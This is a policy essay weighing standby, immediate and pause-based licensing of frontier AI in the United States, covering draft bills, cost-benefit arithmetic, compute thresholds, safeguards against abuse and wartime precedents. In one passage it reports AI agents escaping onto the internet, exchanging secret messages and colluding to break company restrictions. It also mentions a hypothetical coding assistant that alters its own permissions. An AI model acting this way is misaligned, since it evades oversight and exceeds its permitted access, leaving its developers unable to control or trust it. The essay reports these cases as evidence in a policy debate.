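Supporters of this view disagree about what the preparation is for. Winter and Bullock hope that governments will never need to intervene dramatically, and they consider a treaty against frontier development bad policy. Barnett and Scher call the present light-touch approach reckless. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a global halt as the only sufficient response and recommends starting with the Off Switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

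They also disagree about how long governments can safely wait. Winter and Bullock want binding decisions to come when uncertainty is as low as possible. MIRI warns that there may be no "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts governments before a much larger one. MIRI would also accept far more intrusion. Its list of measures includes tracking the location of key researchers, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand government authority.

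### When preparing pays

The case for preparing rests on option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Preparing takes resources, so it makes sense only if the expected benefit is greater than what it uses.

Suppose preparation costs $100 million a year, the sum that the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised for CAISI, and lasts five years. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the government will decide during those years that it needs licensing. Preparation would then save twelve months of delay, and each month of delay would cost society $1 billion. Apart from the $100 million, these figures are invented. The expected saving is 0.10 × 12 × $1 billion, or $1.2 billion, which exceeds the $500 million cost of preparation by $700 million.

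In general, preparing pays when

p × m × L > C

where p is the chance of needing the power, m is the number of months saved, L is the loss for each month of delay and C is the cost of preparing. In the example, the two sides are equal when a month of delay costs about $417 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Expected saving | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
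| Original figures | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Gain of $0.7 billion |
| Chance of need is 2 percent | $0.24 billion | $0.5 billion | Loss of $0.26 billion |
| Preparation saves three months | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | Loss of $0.2 billion |
| Each month costs $10 billion | $12 billion | $0.5 billion | Gain of $11.5 billion |

It helps to price the legal text and the staff separately. If a committee can draft a bill and keep it current for $5 million, and this saves three months, the expected saving is $300 million. The text is then worth its cost even if nobody hires an evaluator. The remaining $495 million is worth spending only if it shortens the wait after the law takes effect by enough to justify the cost.

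A standby power can also do harm just by existing. If there is a 5 percent chance that officials misuse it and cause $20 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, which turns the original gain of $700 million into a loss of $300 million. Winter and Bullock can largely ignore this in their 95-to-5 argument because they chose measures with little potential for abuse, but anyone who applies the argument to licensing has to account for it.

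The same approach can show when waiting is a mistake. Suppose preparation would still leave a six-month delay, and licensing from today would avoid it but cost $10 billion in postponed products. With the original figures, avoiding the delay is worth $600 million, so the government should prepare and wait. But if each month of delay costs more than about $17 billion, it should start licensing now. People who agree about the method can therefore disagree about the policy because they expect very different losses.

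A constant monthly loss also fits some dangers better than others. AI-assisted fraud might do about twice as much damage in two months as in one. A model that escapes human control might do irreversible damage before any government has decided to act, and shortening the delay after that decision would prevent none of it. So p has to mean the chance that the government recognises the need while the power can still help. If MIRI is right that there may be no warning shot, that chance could be small even when the danger is large.

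### Preparation as an excuse

People who want strict rules now may fear that Congress will pass a preparation bill, announce that it has dealt with AI and move on. Winter and Bullock reply that these people should support preparation and keep campaigning for more. They argue that a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, whereas transparency laws have already passed in California and New York. Bullock adds that even people who think radical optionality does not go far enough should prefer it to the status quo. MIRI similarly recommends building the Off Switch before governments are willing to use it.

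That is a good answer for a campaigner who can get either preparation or nothing. It does less to address the worry that Congress passes few laws and may not return to a subject for years. Winter and Bullock rely on this worry when they oppose a broad ban on state AI laws, because they expect that no substantial federal AI law would follow it in the near future. A preparation bill could also use up Congress's limited attention. They accept that preparation may stop being sufficient once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they give no date or test for that moment, so a reluctant government could always say that it has not come yet.

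The danger is greatest with preparations that leave the main vote for later, such as a pre-drafted bill or a larger budget for CAISI, because members who would rather avoid that vote could cite them as proof that they had acted. A dormant power needs no later vote, but the official who holds it could still delay using it. Congress could make delay harder, for example by requiring the Commerce Secretary to explain publicly every six months why the power remains unused.

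## The view that licensing cannot wait for a trigger

Two groups object to writing a licensing law now and using it later. One would let companies keep developing new models but wants compulsory testing or approval to take effect as soon as Congress can pass it. The other wants Congress to halt frontier development until a regulator is ready.

### Binding rules without a pause

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, belongs to the first group. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI objects that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. (The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act came later.) ARI wants the government to set compulsory standards, and developers to test each frontier model before release and add safeguards if the tests find dangerous capabilities. ARI does not call this a licence,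 but if officials check compliance before release, it works much like one.

ARI argues that licensing is urgent because companies have not followed their own rules. It says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years. If so, a dormant law would leave the public relying on promises that companies have already broken.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also want to start now, though with a more limited measure, compulsory testing. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, warning in a letter that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (quoted in Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a bill that would require approval without a pause.

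### Harm before a clear warning

Governments usually regulate after a disaster. Mark and Scher give three examples: the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, launched its fast-track vaccine programme two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and reformed financial regulation only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. In each case the country still functioned and its government could learn from the disaster, but Mark and Scher doubt that this would be true after an accident with a system more intelligent than people.

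Some warnings have already arrived. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, according to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from the companies' products.

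Congress passed no law in response. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) were reporting in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

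The events of 2026 therefore count against the claim that no warning will come, but they support the worry that politicians will not agree that they have seen one. This is a problem for a dormant power because an official has to decide to invoke it. It is less of a problem for a contingent trigger, provided its drafters chose the right event. Immediate licensing also has this problem, since the same Congress would have to vote for it.

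A licensing law already in force would help against an unrecognised danger only if it put the burden of proof on the developer. If the authority must approve any model that it cannot show to be dangerous, it will approve a model whose danger nobody has noticed. Mark and Scher have the stricter rule in mind, under which the developer would have to make a case for safety, starting before development begins.

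MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would threaten everyone even before its developer used it internally. A licence for public release would come too late for that danger, even if it were enacted tomorrow. People who fear that danger need the law to require a licence for training.

### Evidence inside the companies

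Most evidence of danger comes from developers' own tests and from accidents on their own computers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. They asked for mandatory, independent examination both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. An official who has standby power to require licensing but sees none of this evidence will probably use that power late.

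But Congress can require companies to share evidence without requiring them to hold a licence. Several pending bills would do so:

- Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm at all. One is simply losing control of a model.
- The text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on congress.wiki would make developers hand over details of a system's training and design. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, and the testing programme would have to exist within 90 days.
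- Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government compulsory access to frontier models but no power to withhold approval. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance on security threats, and developers could ignore it.
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the office of Rep. George Whitesides describes it, would let federal evaluators ask companies how much of their AI development is automated, including how much work no human reviews.

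A dormant licence combined with duties like these would largely answer the complaint about hidden evidence, but two weaknesses would remain. First, a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing, so the government would also need inspectors with access to the company's systems. Second, a reporting duty gives a company some reason not to look too hard for problems. A licence that puts the burden of proof on the applicant gives it a reason to look, because it needs the evidence for its application.

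The duties would also have to start well before anyone needs them, because they take time to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled how to define an incident serious enough to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

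### Learning by deciding real cases

Inspection is a weaker answer to the argument that regulators learn their job only by doing it. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with making a nerve agent, and an expert needed three days to find the trick behind the two failures. An inspector can report the failures and suggest a fix, but a licensing official has to decide whether two failures are too many, explain why last month's applicant passed with three, and defend the decision against the developer's lawyers. An authority that has made thirty such decisions knows which of its criteria are unworkable, while one that has been dormant for four years would find out during its first emergency.

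Existing proposals offer some support. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan that would require CAISI to test models before release, but let developers release them if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. MIRI values the Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly because it would build the government's technical capacity to assess models. ARI expects a private market for independent checks to take time to develop, so it wants the government to do them at first.

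These are all arguments for practice in testing, which an agency can get without the power to refuse anyone. CAISI could also practise the licensing decision by examining each new frontier model as if the licence were in force, recording whether it would have approved the model, and comparing that verdict with what happened after release. In one respect this would teach CAISI more than real licensing, because a model that failed the review would still be released and CAISI could see whether its verdict was a mistake. A regulator rarely learns this about a model it has refused.

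Practice has limits, though, because developers will argue harder, and perhaps disclose less, when months of revenue depend on the result. Courts generally will not review a decision that binds nobody, so the first appeal and the first ruling on whether the criteria are lawful would come only after licensing began. Regulators probably learn the legal and adversarial parts of the job only by operating a licensing system, but the claim that they learn everything that way is too strong.

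This argument supports a narrow licensing requirement now more strongly than a comprehensive one. Congress could require approval only for a small class of models, such as those that their developers find could help design a pathogen, and keep the wider requirement dormant. The licensing authority would handle real applications and appeals, and its early mistakes would affect few products.

### Starting in a crisis

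Opponents of waiting also say that a crisis is the worst time to open a new regulator. The authority would face its hardest case first, with new staff, while the public demanded an answer within days. The improvised reviews of summer 2026 show part of this problem. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, reports that in August he and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk were opaque.

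A standby statute could have set the standards and procedure in advance, though it would not have supplied experienced staff. A crisis may also be the only time Congress acts. Solender says the parties most commonly cooperate in crises, and notes that the Congress that followed the COVID pandemic and the January 6 attack passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. If that pattern holds, people who insist on licensing before a crisis may not get it, and when the crisis comes they will need a finished text and a trained staff as much as anyone.

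### A pause while the regulator is built

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

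For a new regulator, the main benefit of a pause is that the models stop changing. Suppose the regulator needs 18 months to recruit evaluators and write its tests, and developers release a new generation of models every four months. Tests designed at the start would be four generations out of date when the first application arrived. A pause would let the regulator spend that time studying the models that already exist. It would also prevent developers from releasing more dangerous models before the licence applied to them.

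The pause would also give companies a strong reason to want the department funded and staffed, since they could not build anything new until it opened, while opponents of AI would have a reason to want it left unfunded and unstaffed. The sponsors tie the end of the pause to the department's readiness and not to a date, so Congress could extend the pause indefinitely by withholding the department's budget.

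Others want a pause for different purposes. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. Noor describes it as a way to buy time for strong federal rules in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The moratorium would mainly give Congress time, since companies could go on training models in their existing data centres. MIRI wants a halt to prevent superintelligence, so a working regulator would not be enough to end that halt. Some AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill seem closer to MIRI's view. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

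The two groups differ in more than urgency. The Alliance for Secure AI signed ARI's letter demanding binding standards, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and called for "a more measured approach". A pause also partly conflicts with the argument about learning from real cases, because a regulator would have few new models to judge while building them was banned. The regulator could practise on existing models, but a dormant authority could do that too.

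### What a pause would itself require

Defenders of standby law could offer inspection now and licensing later. Supporters of a pause can reply that inspectors might watch a company build something dangerous and have no power to stop it. The company would have to stop itself, and Sanders's office lists past promises to do so. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to act on these promises.

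An emergency order could fill part of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied one would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. But before issuing an order, officials would have to identify an imminent danger in a particular model. A general pause requires no such finding, which is an advantage if the danger is hard to see.

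However, a compulsory pause would also need an act of Congress, so it faces the same delays. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Neither happened. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, a statement from his office, Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" even to shut down a single rogue model.

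Somebody would also have to enforce the pause before the new department was working. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Those penalties would probably deter large, well-known American developers, but they would not help find a secret training run. Enforcing a ban is easier than running a licensing system, because an inspector has to establish only that training is taking place, not whether the resulting model is safe. The government would still need staff and legal powers to inspect data centres.

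American law would not stop developers in China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both spoken favourably of slowing down if others did too. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements abroad, a task Sanders compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the domestic pause would not wait for them, so the United States would at first bear its disadvantages alone.

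Congress could also build a pause into a standby law by banning unlicensed training from the day an official invokes the statute. That would not satisfy Sanders or MIRI, because development would continue until the official acted.

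## The view that standby powers invite abuse or fix the wrong rules

One objection to standby licensing is that a statute letting one official hold back AI models also lets that official favour some companies over others. A second objection, which would apply even if every official were honest, is that Congress would be writing rules for models nobody has built yet and would probably get some of them wrong. The usual remedy for outdated rules is to let an agency rewrite them, but that would worsen the first problem by giving officials more discretion to abuse.

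### Control over releases as a political weapon

The Center for American Progress bases its fear of abuse on events in the summer of 2026. President Trump stated in his executive order of 2 June that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and by July the administration was approving OpenAI's launch. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have taken it.

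The think tank worries about what a president could do with this control in secret. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. These examples are hypothetical, but the think tank points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and trying to designate it a "supply chain risk".

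The lack of a standby licensing statute did not protect Anthropic from any of this. A defender of standby law can argue that a narrow new power with a fixed procedure is safer than a broad old one that officials stretch. The Center for American Progress partly agrees, since it would consider a temporary power with safeguards.

A new power replaces existing ones only if the statute bars officials from using the old ones. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this for restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to punish a company could give another reason, such as access by foreign customers, and use another statute. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review to apply whichever authority an administration uses, which would remove the incentive to choose a statute that avoids these requirements. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch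 Act goes that far.

### Detention under Regulation 18B

Britain's experience in the Second World War shows that careful legal wording may do little to restrain an official. Regulation 18B, made under an emergency act of 1939, let the Home Secretary detain people without trial. At first he only had to be "satisfied" that detention was necessary. After Members of Parliament objected, the government changed the wording that November to require "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations, or had recently acted against public safety or the defence of the country.

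In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, the government widened the regulation to cover members of organisations that sympathised with the enemy. It detained Oswald Mosley, leader of the British Union of Fascists, and by August it was holding well over a thousand people.

One detainee, Robert Liversidge, sued the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, for false imprisonment and asked for the grounds of his detention. In November 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him by four to one in *Liversidge v Anderson*. The majority held that the Home Secretary had reasonable cause if he honestly believed he did, so he did not need to give a court his reasons. Lord Atkin dissented, accusing his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". In 1979 Lord Diplock said that the majority had been wrong.

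Parliament had won the stricter wording, but the judges read it as if it were the looser one. The regulation did not specify that a court should decide what was reasonable, or what evidence the Home Secretary had to produce. Checks outside the courts did more for the detainees. An advisory committee heard their objections, and many were released as a result, although the Home Secretary could reject its advice. He also had to tell Parliament every month how many people he was holding and how often he had overruled the committee.

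Britain feared invasion in 1940, and American judges might well be firmer about an order against an AI company in peacetime. But officials would invoke a standby power in an emergency, when judges are most inclined to trust them.

### The tariff ruling

The US Supreme Court stopped a president from stretching a standby power in 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president use broad economic powers after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), no president had used it to impose tariffs until Trump did in February 2025.

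On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, and the majority reasoned that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing. Congress had listed eight other verbs in the same clause, and the majority thought it would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, including Chief Justice Roberts, who found it "telling" that nobody had used the act this way for almost half a century.

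The ruling came more than a year after Trump announced the first tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the amount collected at over $130 billion, and the Cato Institute estimates that the tariffs cost each American household $1,000 in 2025. Within hours of losing, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute.

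On that timetable, an AI developer could win its case after its model was obsolete. A court cannot restore a company's lead over competitors the way it can order the government to repay a tariff.

Courts are also better at checking officials who exceed their powers than officials who misuse them. The importers won because the 1977 act did not mention tariffs, but a standby act would explicitly authorise licensing. A developer that an official had singled out would therefore have to show that the official's reasons were false or a pretext, which puts it closer to Liversidge's position than to the importers'.

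### Rules written ahead of the facts

Supporters of light regulation worry more about what the statute will contain than about who holds the power. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the Cato Institute, observes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed AI rules. The administration, which says it prefers light regulation, could veto any bill, and Londono sees this as an opening for modest rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The veto may be a weaker protection than he hopes, since the administration built the approval system that the Center for American Progress describes.

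*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), offers an alternative. It would require transparency from frontier developers and rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It would also set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulation. The attraction is that judges would rule on harms that had actually happened. But this works only if the victims can sue and the company can pay, which may not be true of the catastrophes that licensing is meant to prevent.

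Standby licensing could also allow a learning period, since nobody would need a licence until an official invoked the power. Ball's approach still has an advantage here, because a standby statute would fix its main definitions before the learning began.

A definition written with recent incidents in mind can still fail to cover them. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which began during a test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an identical event would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency power.

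In other respects the definition is very wide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any model that, outside testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that altered its own permissions to finish a job faster could qualify, even if it did no harm. An order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue one in response to many different incidents.

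### How a computing threshold ages

Critics of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill objected to the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in its definitions. They expected the threshold to cover models that the drafters had not meant to regulate, and later perhaps to miss the dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act, which came two years later, uses the same figure.

A threshold can fail in both directions because a given amount of computing buys more capability over time and also costs less. Suppose that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If the first model at that level took C₀ operations, then matching it t years later takes

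C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

If C₀ is 2 × 10²⁶, the law covers the first model. A year later a developer can match that model with about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and after two years with about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Both figures are below the threshold, so the law would exempt a model as dangerous as the one it was written for.

Meanwhile, suppose the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million in four years. Many more companies could then afford to cross the threshold, including some whose models were well behind the frontier and no longer worried anyone. (Both rates are invented, but the direction of each is not in much doubt.)

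A training threshold also does not count the computation used to run a finished model. A developer can get better results from such a model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies on the same problem and keeping the best answer. The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. But it does not count the computation used to answer questions. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would remain exempt even if its operator used a thousand times the usual computation on each answer.

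### What updating clauses can and cannot do

The 2024 model bill partly addressed this criticism because it let the new agency change the technical thresholds by regulation. The critics replied that the bill also set the method of regulation, which the agency could not correct by changing a threshold. For example, if the main danger came from running thousands of copies of a model, a regulator might need rules for data centres instead of a lower threshold for training.

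The two July bills handle updating very differently. The AI Kill Switch Act initially covers models whose computing would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. As those prices fall, a developer can buy more computing before reaching the threshold. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and it could tighten or loosen them.

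Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take at least 180 days to come into effect. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, which would normally call for a lower threshold, but it only allows thresholds to be raised.

An updating clause also fails if nobody carries out the updates. A dormant licensing office with little money and no applicants might skip its yearly review, and few people would notice until an official invoked the law. Congress could reduce this risk by assigning the review to CAISI, which already evaluates new models.

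Flexible definitions also make abuse easier. An official who can redefine "frontier model" can draw the line just above a friendly company's model and just below a rival's. Congress could require the agency to use one measure for every developer, publish its reasons and apply changes only to future models. Congress would also have to stay within constitutional limits on delegating decisions to an agency. These conditions would slow updates, but an agency can make most of them in quiet periods, when speed matters less.

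### Open-weight models

Companies that publish model weights have particular reason to fear rules written for hosted services. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. A licence that required any of these things would in effect ban open weights, whether or not Congress meant it to. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, opposed the 2024 California bill partly because it feared liability for what other people did with those models.

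The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem. It covers only companies that operate a model, offer it through a hosted service or similar channel, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only published weights would fall outside the initial definition, as would academic and other non-commercial projects. However, when the department updated the definitions, it would have to consider how developers release their weights, so this could change.

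The FRONTIER Act is less clear. Its threshold counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a court might decide that a three-person company trained a frontier model when it only fine-tuned a very large open one. The company would then face the bill's reporting duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The drafters may not have intended this, and adding one sentence to the bill would settle it.

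Defenders of licensing can reply that because nobody can recall published weights, the last chance to stop a dangerous model is before publication. That is a good reason to test open models before release, and their developers can have them tested as easily as any other developer can. The objection is much stronger against licence conditions that assume the developer will still control the model after release.

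### The safeguards in the current drafts

None of the main drafts is a dormant licensing power, but their emergency orders show which protections Congress is considering. The two July bills compare as follows:

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has already occurred |
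| Review within the department | Developer can request a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 days of the request | Developer can petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days, and silence counts as refusal |
| Review by a court | Once the order is final; constitutional claims can come earlier | On a petition filed within 60 days of the order |
| Is the order suspended meanwhile? | No, unless a court suspends a final order | The petition to the Secretary does not suspend it |
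| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time, renewable | No limit |
| Maximum penalty for defying it | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day |
| Role of Congress | Notice within 3 days; reports twice a year | A report on each order, with no deadline |
| Sunset clause | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act has the more careful procedure. At the hearing, the Commerce Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. These rules deal with much of what went wrong in Liversidge's case, although the Secretary would choose the hearing officer.

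The bill's main weakness is the delay before judicial review. A provisional order can last 45 days, during which courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. The June 2026 export controls lasted 18 days. If the Commerce Secretary had used a provisional order instead, it could have ended before a court could consider whether the evidence justified it. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the reasons for a provisional order.

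Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could go to a federal appeals court straight away. But an order would have no expiry date, so if the developer lost its appeal, the restriction could continue indefinitely without anyone having to justify it again. Congress could combine this bill's immediate access to a court with the other bill's automatic expiry.

Other drafts strike a different balance. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the 72 hours start when the evaluator finishes its assessment, not when the threat first appears. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, civil penalties, and emergency authority only for what Rep. Sara Jacobs's office calls "serious and immediate danger".

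Neither July bill includes the congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests. An override is hard to design because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. The president must also sign the measure, or Congress must overcome a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. A better design would make an order, or the activation of a licensing power, expire after a few months unless Congress votes to continue it. The president could not then use a veto to keep it in force.

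### Which safeguards cost speed

A safeguard delays the first order only if the official must satisfy it before acting. The clearest example is a judge's approval. Judges can grant urgent orders within hours, but the department must first gather enough evidence to persuade one. Giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem also takes time, so the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary skip this step if the danger is too close, as long as the Secretary explains why in writing.

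Suspending an order during an appeal would be worse than a delay, because a developer could keep a dangerous model running just by appealing. Both bills keep orders in force during an appeal, so a company with a good case must obey a bad order until the appeal is decided. That is why the length of the wait matters so much.

Most other safeguards do not delay the first order. An official can issue an order on Monday and then have to notify Congress by Thursday, defend it in court the following week and justify it again after 45 days. High penalties do not delay the first order either, and they make compliance more likely. Congress could also compensate developers for orders that courts later strike down. This would cost money but would not delay orders, and neither July bill provides for it.

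These later checks take staff time. An understaffed department might not finish its findings within 45 days and would then have to let a justified order lapse. Expiry dates therefore work best if the department already has evaluators who can gather the evidence.

Licensing needs additional protection against delay, because an official can block a model by not deciding on the application. Court review of refusals does not help a developer still waiting for a decision. Congress could set a deadline after which the developer may release the model, but an overwhelmed regulator would let untested models through. A safer rule would let the developer ask a court to order the authority to decide within days. This would keep the ban in place and force the authority to give reasons.

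A sunset clause on the standby power itself would address both objections. If the power ended after five years unless Congress renewed it, Congress would have to look at how officials had used it and whether the definitions still made sense. Officials could act just as fast during those five years. The risk is that opponents could then end the power by doing nothing. In July 2023 the US programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorism lapsed after a single senator blocked a quick vote to extend it. Congress could lower that risk by setting the expiry date well away from elections and requiring a vote on renewal a year in advance.

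## Does a ready text become law faster?

Britain in 1939 and the United States in 1933, 1945 and 2008 offer a rough test of whether a pre-drafted bill passes sooner than one written from scratch. Each time, officials had done some of the work before they asked for a vote. Two of the laws passed in a day and one in two weeks. In the 1945 case, a bill to control atomic energy, Congress dropped the prepared text and took ten months to pass a different one.

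### Britain, August 1939

Britain entered the First World War with no emergency bill ready. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament, Home Secretary Sir Samuel Hoare recalled that his predecessor had come to the House of Commons in August 1914 with "only half a sheet of notes". Both Houses gave him the powers anyway by passing the Defence of the Realm Act on 8 August, four days after Britain declared war. *A Very British Dictatorship*, a study of the act, notes that they did so without any meaningful debate.

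The haste caused trouble later. By Hoare's count, the government needed about half a dozen of these acts before the war ended. People who challenged its actions in court often won, according to *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of Britain's official war history.

In 1924 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war on the Cabinet's behalf, began studying the powers the government would need in another war. A catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence* papers lists a War Emergency Legislation Committee that met from 1925 to 1937, another committee on the main bill and its regulations from 1935, and a War Legislation Committee from 1937 until the war. By July 1937 the parent committee had approved a draft bill and a comprehensive code of regulations. Over the next two years officials drafted about forty more bills on subjects that needed separate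 legislation.

These drafts belonged to the War Book, a larger plan that set out what each department should do as war approached. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, argues that Britain could not have produced the 1939 edition without a continuous series of War Books going back to 1911. Mason also finds a weakness, drawing on the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant on the War Book sub-committee. The planners had assumed that officials who had never seen the book could activate it.

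Once the text was finished, ministers still had to decide whether to introduce the bill before an emergency, at the start of one, or after fighting began. In April 1939 the Cabinet chose the start of an emergency and agreed to split the regulations into two sets, one for the period before war and one for the war itself. On 22 August, after news that Germany and the Soviet Union were about to sign a pact, the Cabinet decided to ask Parliament to pass the bill in a single day.

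Hoare opened the Commons debate at 6.45 p.m. on 24 August. According to Hansard, the Lords were debating the bill by 9.44, and shortly after ten the Speaker announced that it had become law. The first regulations followed within days.

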